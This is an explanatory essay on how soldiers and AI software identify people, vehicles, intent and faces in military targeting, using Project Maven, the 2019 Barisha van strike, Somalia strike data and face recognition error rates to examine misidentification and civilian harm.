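# Human judgement and machine perception in ambiguous military situations: identity, emotion, intent and the decision to attack

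## What an observer must establish before an attack

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and how. Before anyone fires, a soldier, an analyst or software must establish what is present, who it is, what that person is about to do and whether the law protects them. People have always made these judgements by eye, and militaries now also use software that finds vehicles in imagery, matches faces and ranks possible targets.

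Telling fighters from civilians is hardest where fighters dress like civilians and live among them. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic study of American operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, cites a 2013 US military review which found that misidentification, in which troops take civilians for the enemy, was the primary cause of the civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the Pentagon gutted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response mission, and that the backlash might bring part of it back. That death toll is not a count of recognition errors, because some civilians die in attacks on correctly identified targets.

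Suppose a drone's infrared camera shows a man crouching beside a rural road at night. He has a long object next to him and seems to be digging. An army lawyer described a very similar scene to the Harvard researchers, saying that troops on the ground might recognise a farmer working on his irrigation ditch, while someone in a helicopter might think at once of a roadside bomb. The 2013 review mentions an actual airstrike on people who were digging, for what turned out to be innocent reasons, next to a road that military forces used.

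The observer watching the video must determine whether something is there, what it is, who it is, what the person feels or intends, and what the person's legal status is.

An observer detects that something is there by its contrast, such as a warm shape against colder ground, which could be a man, a dog or a rock still giving off the day's heat. The observer then uses outline, size and movement to tell what it is. The long object matters here, since a shovel, a rifle and a length of pipe can all fill the same few pixels. A better camera or a lower pass will improve both judgements, because they depend mostly on the image. The man's identity is harder to establish from the image alone. His face is probably out of view from overhead, so an analyst would have to identify him through other evidence, such as the house he walked out of, a phone or an informant's account. The video shows him digging,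 but an analyst has to infer whether he is doing so in order to kill someone. That inference depends on whether bombs have gone off on this road before and on when the farmers of this valley take their turn at the water. Determining his legal status requires all of these facts and a rule to apply to them.

Answering one question correctly does not answer the next. The crew might establish beyond dispute that the object is a rifle, but its owner might still be a civilian in a district where civilians carry guns. A mistake about one question can, however, distort judgements about the others. Once somebody has called a pipe a rocket launcher, the crew is more likely to interpret a crouch as preparation for an ambush.

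One person does not usually answer all five questions. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and estimated that intelligence staff perform roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. A pilot may therefore receive an answer to "who is it?" without learning what doubts the intelligence staff had about it.

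### Positive identification and the presumption of civilian status

Before they attack, American forces need positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful military target. An army handbook cited by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic gives two ways to establish it, through what a person does or through the group he belongs to.

The terms for conduct, "hostile act" and "hostile intent", come from the US standing rules of engagement, the military's permanent orders on when to use force. The rules date from June 2005 and were still current when the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) appeared. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against them. Both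 terms also cover force used or threatened to obstruct the mission of US forces. If the man on the verge shoots at a patrol, he has committed a hostile act, and the crew doesn't need to infer his intent. If he is only digging, the crew has to judge from that whether he poses an imminent threat.

Once a competent authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members because of their membership alone, without seeing them do anything threatening, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through sickness or wounds. The observer therefore has to establish that a person belongs to the force, and the person's immediate intentions don't matter. With someone not identified as a member, the observer has to judge intent and may never need to know who the person is.

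Much of the argument over hostile intent concerns the word "imminent". Under the standing rules it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and troops are to judge it from all the facts they know at the time. The Harvard clinic objects that this explains only what imminence is not and sets no outer time limit. The clinic adds that the American rule is broader than NATO's and than earlier American ones. The rule is broad because a bomb under a road may kill people in a convoy the next day, and a rule that required immediate danger would prevent troops from attacking the man burying it until it was too late to stop him. But when the harm is further off, an observer can see less of it and has to rely more on his own expectations.

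Rules of engagement are a state's own orders, and they rest on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its duty of distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty the United States has not joined, a civilian is anyone outside the listed categories of armed forces, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are disabled by wounds. Both changes can be hard to recognise.

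The Pentagon long resisted the rule that people and objects must be presumed protected in cases of doubt. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of legal commentaries in Articles of War, recounts that the 2015 edition of the US Law of War Manual quoted the treaty's wording but denied that customary law contained any such presumption. In the same series, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts quote the older reasoning that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians and weaken respect for the law. The 2023 revision reversed this position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. In announcing the change, the U.S. Department of Defense also pointed to a new section on the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets, and affirmed that commanders may still act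 quickly on good-faith assessments.

Brian Cox, a retired army judge advocate, thinks the presumption is superfluous. He argues that a person is already a civilian by definition if there is no information that they belong to an armed force, and that the word "presume" adds only confusion and a risk of hesitation. He also notes that the manual gives no standard of proof for overcoming the presumption. This last objection is the most important, because a presumption only settles what to do when nothing is known. The man on the verge is presumed to be a civilian at the start of the night, but the manual leaves it to the observer's judgement how much digging it takes to change that.

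### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A sentry and a neural network can be tested in the same way. A tester shows the observer many cases with known answers and counts four outcomes: hits (hostile people flagged), misses (hostile people not flagged), false alarms (harmless people flagged) and correct rejections (harmless people not flagged). The hit rate is the share of hostile people flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless people flagged. Both rates are needed to judge an observer, since one who flags everybody has a perfect hit rate.

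Each yes or no depends on the observer's degree of suspicion, which software usually computes as a number and which in a soldier is closer to a feeling. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the observer raises the alarm. Lowering it catches more hostile people but also more harmless ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examined lie-detector screening of security staff, explains that at any given accuracy, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error always increases the other. Only a more accurate test reduces both. Two sentries who see equally well may therefore shoot at very different rates because their thresholds differ, for example if one of them lost a friend to a car bomb last week.

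The legal terms for certainty define this threshold only loosely. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as one fixed line, at which the attacker is "certain enough". Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the legal minimum varies with conditions on the ground and may be stricter outside areas of active fighting. Analysts and commanders also don't share a vocabulary for certainty. Under the US intelligence community's writing standards, an event can be "likely" at 55 percent, so an analyst who reports that the man is likely laying a bomb may mean slightly better than even odds, while a commander may take the report to mean reasonable certainty.

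The consequences of a false identification depend on how the system's output is used. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares two arrangements. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it, so a false identification can lead directly to lethal force. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, and an error causes harm only if that person acts on it. Both could use the same recognition software, with the same error rates. States have argued for years about whether to allow autonomous weapon systems.

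### What counts as the right answer

All of this scoring requires ground truth, an independently known right answer. Identity has one, because fingerprints or DNA can confirm whether two photographs show the same man. A laboratory can therefore test a face-matching system on thousands of pairs and publish its error rates. Ground truth is usually available for objects too, because somebody can go and look at the shovel.

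An observer's judgement of intent often cannot be checked, even afterwards. Suppose a drone crew sees a man digging by a road. If the crew kills him and searchers find a bomb, his intent is clear, but finding only a hole leaves it uncertain. If the crew lets him go and nothing explodes, he may have been a farmer, or a bomb-layer who heard the drone and went home. Emotion is even harder to verify because no instrument measures fear directly. Researchers compare an observer's judgement with what the person reports feeling, with the emotion they asked an actor to display, or with what other onlookers think, though this last comparison measures agreement rather than truth. Two competent lawyers can also accept every fact about the man and still disagree about his legal status.

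Military records seldom show which actions were taken as signs of hostile intent. The Harvard clinic describes a Pentagon press release about an incident in August 2010, in which two Afghan civilians did not respond to warnings as they approached a medical evacuation helicopter. According to the release, the force determined that the two had displayed hostile intent and fired, killing one and wounding the other. The release did not specify which of their actions gave that impression, so anyone trying to learn from the case, or to train software on it, would know the judgement and the outcome but not which behaviour prompted the judgement.

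### Ten hostile people in ten thousand

Even an observer whose error rates are known and fairly low can be wrong nearly every time it raises the alarm, if very few of the people it observes are what it is looking for. The share who are is called the base rate. Suppose 10,000 people pass a checkpoint and 10 of them are hostile. A guard or camera system catches 90 percent of the hostile people and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. It will correctly flag 9 people and wrongly flag about 500.

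| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Of roughly 509 alarms, 9 are right, which is under 2 percent. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Raising the hit rate to 100 percent barely helps, because the detector then finds 10 hostile people among about 510 alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in twenty to about one in 1,100. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9 percent of people correctly, compared with 95 percent for this one.

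The National Research Council reached the same result for spies. It imagined screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a test more accurate than any polygraph was likely to be in the field. Between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who failed would be innocent, depending on the threshold. The council also considered a weaker test, set to catch half of the liars. Among criminal suspects with an even chance of guilt, 81 percent of those who failed would be lying, compared with 0.4 percent among employees with one liar in a thousand. The base rate mattered far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test, and the council added that nobody ever knows the base rate in screening.

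One army officer told the Harvard clinic that when someone came too close to a checkpoint and his unit began its warning procedures, nine times out of ten the person had not been paying attention. That is one man's recollection, but other people the clinic interviewed described many innocent reasons for not stopping, including failed brakes, a loud radio, missing glasses and a pregnant woman on the way to hospital. An army lawyer described the opposite reasoning, that a driver who keeps coming after a warning shot has seen it, knows the rules and can be presumed to mean harm.

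With numbers like these, an alarm justifies a second check but is a poor reason to shoot. The *Operational Law Handbook* takes roughly this approach to checkpoint warnings, treating them as a way to assess a threat. Signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots slow a vehicle down, and the driver's response gives clues to his intent. If a second test with the same error rates examined only the 509 people flagged, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 8 hostile people and 25 harmless ones. About one alarm in four would then be correct, but one more hostile person would get through. That independence is hard to achieve. A driver whose brakes have failed will fail to stop for the sign, the laser and the warning shot for the same reason, so soldiers learn little more from three warnings than from one.

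## Finding people, vehicles and weapons in images

Much of the software that armed forces use to search for targets begins with an object detector, a program that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a label and a score. The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to run such programs on drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book about the project by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who is the source of much of what the public knows about it. Google supplied early algorithms and left after its employees protested. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which shows analysts the detections on the same screen as other intelligence.

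### How a detector produces a label

To train a neural network to find objects in images, people first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each one from a fixed list. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a decade of research on finding people from the air. One public collection it describes, VisDrone, has 2.6 million boxes on images that small drones took from 30 to 100 metres up. The network predicts the boxes and labels, and a training program compares these predictions with the human answers and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can label new images, provided they resemble the training images.

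The detector starts by proposing candidate boxes in a new image. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that might contain something and then classifies each one, while a one-stage detector does both in a single pass. Every box gets a score for each class, such as 0.71 for "vehicle" and 0.08 for "person". Several boxes usually land on the same object, so the program keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes those that overlap it heavily. It also discards every box that scores below a threshold set by the developers or users. A label with a score of 0.71 is not necessarily right 71% of the time, and developers can learn how often it is right only by testing the detector on labelled images from the kind of place where it will be used.

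A detector's threshold involves the same trade-off as a sentry's, but testers score a detector slightly differently. They cannot calculate a false alarm rate as they could at a checkpoint, because an empty field doesn't contain a fixed number of things for the detector to correctly ignore. Instead they report precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall, another name for the hit rate. Someone who calls a detector "60 percent accurate" could mean either.

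In video, a tracking program links the boxes from one frame to the next. It uses an object's speed and direction to predict where its box will be in the next frame, then pairs the prediction with the new box that is closest or looks most similar. This removes false detections that appear in only one frame, but it does little about a rock that looks like a car, because the rock will look like a car in later frames too. Trackers can also confuse two vehicles that pass under the same trees, which attaches what analysts had learned about one vehicle to the other.

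The label "vehicle" means that the pixels in a box resemble training images that people labelled "vehicle". It carries no information about who is driving, where they are going or why. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Manson recalled an early demonstration that used a motorbike chase from a James Bond film, with labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" appearing on the screen. "It is simply just identifying what is in front of you," she said.

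How much a label helps with positive identification depends on who owns such objects. Few civilians drive tanks, so a correct "tank" label is strong evidence of a military target, whereas a correct "pickup truck" label provides almost none. The system is also limited to a fixed list of labels. If the developers included "rifle" but not "shovel", the system can only label the shovel beside a man digging at the roadside as a rifle or some other wrong object, or fail to detect it.

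### Coverage, fatigue and sensors

The strongest argument for using detectors is that people never look at much of the imagery that drones and satellites collect. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in Iraq and Afghanistan the US military had more cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the video. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

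People also get worse at watching as time passes. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice the usual length. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Observers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Most surveillance video is closer to the second case. A detector applies the same threshold in its tenth hour as in its first, but it also keeps missing whatever it missed at the start.

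Kraus recounts an early success during an American raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Human observers can also miss people whose presence should stop an attack. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* describes a 2018 strike on a vehicle in Somalia in which the American team overlooked a four-year-old girl, Mariam. The team then fired again at Mariam and her mother, Luul, as they ran away, and its investigation file recorded the two of them as a sole "survivor". The next day the US military announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A detector that marked two people instead of one might have saved Mariam and Luul, if someone had checked its output in the seconds between the missiles.

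Maven also takes in infrared and radar images. Infrared cameras work in the dark because they record heat, and radar satellites can see through cloud because they send out pulses that pass through it. People can read these images too, so the ability to see at night or through cloud comes from the sensor rather than the algorithm. The software makes it faster to bring the sources together. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

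### What the Maven figures measure

Maven's team had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later found that the models could sometimes help, Kraus writes, even though more than half of the detections were wrong. Manson's book also puts the first generation's detection accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions below 30 percent, and at times below 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept.

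In a later test, human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the Maven software, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of a Bloomberg report. The summary does not give the number of false detections on either side, the difficulty of the images or the time the analysts had. Without the false detections, readers cannot tell whether the analysts were better at recognizing objects or reported them on weaker evidence.

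The comparison also leaves out how much imagery each can examine. Suppose a month of satellite imagery contains 1,000 tanks and the analysts have time to examine a tenth of it. If they find 84 percent of the tanks in that tenth, they will find about 84. Software that examines all the imagery and finds 60 percent will find about 600, plus an unknown number of false detections that somebody has to check. An army looking for tank columns might reasonably prefer the software, while a crew deciding whether to fire at a particular vehicle would want the analyst.

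The most widely repeated figure for Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps did this in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

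CSIS repeats this comparison, and so does *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment on whether West Point cadets follow wrong advice from an algorithm. Both rely on Probasco, so the repetition adds no new evidence. Her comparison is about efficiency, which is how the corps's commander judged the project. It doesn't show that 20 people with software make as few mistakes as 2,000 without it, especially where civilians are present, since there are none on a practice range.

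Probasco writes that Army leaders described a further goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. By 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran much of Maven, was saying the system could already handle 1,000 an hour, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war.

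CSIS wrote in 2026 that the system had by all accounts improved dramatically since those exercises, and credited it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The number of targets struck shows that the system is fast, but CSIS gave no current error rates, and the 60 percent figure is too old to show how accurate the system is now.

### New terrain, decoys and small objects

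Detectors do worst on images unlike the ones they were trained on. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance fell when the weather shifted. Developers were there to improve it, and the programme issued updates every 90 days. A unit in combat may not notice such a drop, because the screen is empty both when the detector misses trucks under snow and when the road has no trucks.

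Reports of where Maven performs poorly appear to conflict. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, the training data emphasises deserts and the success rate drops elsewhere. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as known problems, but also reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Both could be true, since deserts differ from one another and a dust storm can change how a desert looks. A single accuracy figure for "desert" would then be of little use to a commander who needs to know how accurate Maven is in a particular place at a particular time.

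Decoys and camouflage exploit a detector's reliance on appearance. A decoy looks like a target and causes false alarms, while camouflage breaks up a target's outline and causes misses. Other sensors can help. For example, a thermal camera can show that an inflatable tank has no warm engine, but the enemy can put a heater inside it. Human analysts also fall for decoys, but they can ask why a tank has left no tracks in the mud. A detector that scores one boxed region of the image at a time does not use such evidence from the rest of the scene.

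Small objects are hard for any observer to identify. Gorgon Stare, a camera system that the US military flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, recorded about 15 centimetres of ground per pixel from an altitude of 7,000 metres, according to Nguyen and colleagues. At that scale a car is about 30 pixels long and 12 wide, and a standing person seen from directly above covers roughly three pixels by two. A metre-long shovel or rifle is about seven pixels long and less than one pixel wide. Better software cannot recover a difference in shape that the camera did not record, though the way a person moves in video may give a clue.

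Nguyen and colleagues also report that when researchers applied well-known detectors directly to aerial images, performance fell by 50 percent for Cascade R-CNN and by 30 percent for Faster R-CNN, compared with ordinary ground-level photographs. Both designs date from the 2010s. The drops measure how badly a detector copes with an unfamiliar viewpoint, so they don't indicate how well a newer detector trained on aerial images would perform.

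Some of the drop also comes from the scoring. In these tests a box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. If a box is three pixels too far right and three too low, the overlap is 0.89 for an object 100 pixels square, which passes. For a person 10 pixels square, the same error gives an overlap of 0.32, which counts as a miss even though any analyst looking at the screen would see the person at once.

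### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. According to Manson's book, as reported in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack on it.

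Three men were in the van. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat survived but lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm. He told NPR that they were farm labourers who had been working at an olive press, and that his friends were driving him home by the shortest route. An aid group has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the attack.

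NPR sued for the Pentagon's confidential 2020 report on the incident and published the report's findings from a redacted copy in 2023. According to the report, troops saw the van at 11:26 pm as it approached a junction where US forces had just fought combatants. It turned onto the road towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit it when it kept going. NPR calculated that a driver travelling at only 15 miles an hour would have had two or three seconds to react, on an unlit road. The men fled the van, and US forces fired at them again.

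General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, told reporters a few days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards his forces (NPR, 2020). A military spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, argued that anyone with no business there would have stopped and turned around at the warning shots, but this van accelerated. According to Airwars, he added that the men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands. Airwars also records that they never opened fire and that the military found no evidence they were armed. A pilot had taken a second explosion in the van as a sign that it carried weapons, but the Pentagon's later review could not establish what the explosion was.

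Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* describes a 14-page review in which the US military rejected the claim that the raid had harmed civilians. The reviewers classed the men as "unlawful enemy belligerents" but apparently never contacted Barakat. One analyst recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence behind that label, but Central Command later told NPR that it had no record of anyone producing one. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but has never released the results, Shabibi writes.

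If Manson's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. The whole dispute is about what the three men intended, which people inferred from the junction, the direction of travel and the failure to stop. A driver on his way home would have produced the same clues. A more accurate detector would have drawn the same box around the van, perhaps with a higher confidence score.

The detection was still useful, because the van might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. If fighters had been inside, the alert might have saved American lives. But the commander received it in the middle of a raid, with soldiers a few hundred metres up the road, and the software could not provide the information he needed next.

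### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, which Airwars and The Intercept published together on 18 November 2026, is mainly about Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, and Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, which can be used to calculate the deaths per strike.

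| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. If strikes had kept killing civilians at the earlier rate, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60, so the extra strikes account for roughly two thirds of the increase. The rest reflects more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the number of such strikes was small, around 9 in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. A rise that large in the share would appear by chance about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

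Maven could have contributed to both changes. The project's aims included finding more targets and attacking them faster, and the rise in strikes is consistent with that. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the risk in each one. The date Maven came into use is also uncertain, because the operators in Somalia at first disconnected the software.

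The death counts are contested. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from American actions in the country at between 91 and 167, of which the US military has confirmed five. Airwars works from local reports, and the military from its own assessments of who was a militant, so they may disagree about whether a particular dead man was a civilian as well as about how many people died.

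Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the same figures don't show that it increased harm. Maven's supporters have also made untested claims. Kraus reports that after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project.

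A proper test would compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same period. That requires a record of which strikes used it, and the US military may not have one. A strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets that night. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the official had described.

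## Recognising a person by the face

A detector only marks that a person is in an image. Face recognition software tries to identify the person by comparing the face with photographs of known people. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to check passports, and armies use it at checkpoints and to look for wanted men. With good photographs, the best software now makes far fewer mistakes than most people. But armed forces seldom have good photographs of the people they want to identify, and searching a large database creates errors even with good ones.

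### How software compares two faces

Face recognition software matches photographs in five steps. It first detects the face, then aligns it by rotating and scaling the image so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions. Third, a neural network converts the aligned face into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, none of which represents a single feature such as the nose or jaw. Developers train the network on millions of photographs labelled by person, until it produces similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The network learns to disregard expression because the training photographs show the same person with different expressions. Fourth, the software calculates a similarity score for two vectors, usually from the angle between them. Fifth, it reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

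A face recognition score, like a detector's score, is not a probability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent tests of face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Watson of NIST warn in *State of the Art in Biometrics* against reading scores as "percentage matches". Each developer uses its own scale. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6,804 and another at 0.41, and both were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm scored the pair at 2,521, too low to count as a match on its scale.

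One-to-one matching, or verification, compares two images to decide whether they show the same person. A soldier does this when he checks a man's face against the photograph on the man's identity card. The comparison can produce a false match, which declares two different people to be the same person, or a false non-match, which fails to recognise that two images show one person. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold for a match.

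One-to-many matching, or identification, compares one face with a gallery of known people. A checkpoint camera does this when it checks every passer-by against a wanted list. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the proportion of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the proportion of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them.

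Users can also run a one-to-many search without a threshold. The program then returns its closest candidates for a person to review, even if the right person is not in the gallery. Police generally work this way, and the first publicly known wrongful arrest from face recognition began with such a search. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case from the court record. An analyst in Michigan submitted a poor still from a shop's security camera to two algorithms, which searched about 49 million images and returned 243 candidates each. An expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams was ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list, which was a reason for doubt. The analyst nevertheless found several features that seemed consistent with the still, and the Detroit police arrested Williams,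 who was innocent.

### False matches in large galleries

An algorithm that almost never confuses two strangers can still return the wrong person in most searches of a large gallery, because each search gives it so many chances to be wrong. Suppose the false match rate is *FMR* and the gallery holds *N* people, none of whom is the person in the photograph. Each comparison correctly stays below the threshold with probability 1 − *FMR*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* of them stay below it with probability (1 − *FMR*)^*N*. The search returns at least one false match in every other case, so

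FPIR = 1 − (1 − *FMR*)^*N*

If the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million and the gallery holds one million people, the probability of no false match is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.37, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 63 percent. For small galleries, the FPIR is close to *N* × FMR, where *N* is the number of people in the gallery, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the false positives.

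| People in the gallery | Searches that return a false match, at an FMR of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 12 million | over 99.9% |

To bring the rate down to 1 percent in a gallery of a million, the owner would have to raise the threshold until the false match rate was about one in 100 million. The system would then miss more people who are in the gallery. A short list of wanted men is therefore much safer to search than a national database. Even with a short list, false matches may outnumber true ones, because most people who pass a checkpoint are not on it.

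According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores so that the false positive rate stays constant however large the gallery becomes. A buyer cannot calculate such an algorithm's search performance from its one-to-one results and has to test it with real searches.

The formula also assumes that any two strangers are equally likely to match, which is untrue of faces. Grother's 2026 talk includes results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone. The algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Polish-born men, one in 6,000 pairs of Iraqi-born men and one in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian-born men. Liguori's summary of the talk gives false match rates from about one in 16,000 to one in 72 across groups.

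Pairs of men from different regions matched far less often, so the composition of the gallery matters as well as its size. If an army used that threshold to search a gallery of 10,000 men from one country for a countryman who was not in it, the formula gives a false match in about 34 percent of searches for a Polish man, 81 percent for an Iraqi and more than 99 percent for a Ghanaian. A competent operator would set a higher threshold for a gallery of this size. But a wanted list in a war consists largely of young men from one place, and the camera is pointed at other young men from the same place, so an error rate measured on a mixed population will underestimate the false matches.

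Relatives are even harder to tell apart. Identical twins usually score above the threshold for a match. When NIST staff searched a gallery of 12 million people using a photo of a colleague's sister, ten algorithms all ranked the colleague first, though with weak scores. A wanted man's brothers often live with him, so a team watching the house is quite likely to photograph one of them.

### How well people match strangers

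People are worse at matching faces than most of them expect. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people judged whether pairs of photographs showed one person or two, and were right 89.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Merino and colleagues treat this as close to the best that untrained people can do, because the photographs were sharp, well lit and taken from the front, and both pictures of a person were taken in the same session.

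The Kent Face Matching Test, designed to be more realistic, paired a passport-style photograph with a student identity picture taken, on average, almost nine months earlier or later, with more variation in pose, lighting and expression. The 60 participants scored 66 percent. A soldier checking a line of cars against a photograph has a harder task, because the test used indoor photographs of cooperative students and its participants were sitting comfortably.

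Most people find these results surprising because they recognise their friends and family so easily. In 2011 the psychologist Rob Jenkins and his colleagues gave people 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities, 20 of each, and asked them to make a pile for each person. Dutch participants, who knew the faces, nearly always made two piles, while British participants, who did not, typically made seven or eight.

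People recognise familiar faces better than unfamiliar ones because they have learned how those faces vary. Somebody who has seen a face in many lights, moods and haircuts knows what stays the same. With a stranger, an observer has one or two photographs and must guess whether a wider jaw means a different man or a different camera lens. The advantage of familiarity holds even in poor images. Mike Burton and colleagues found in 1999 that students could identify their own lecturers in low-quality security video, while people who did not know the lecturers did badly, including police officers experienced in identifying people.

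A neighbour or an informant who knows a man may identify him better than a trained soldier who has studied his photograph. But the neighbour may have a grudge against him, which a test of face recognition cannot detect.

### Examiners and algorithms on the same test

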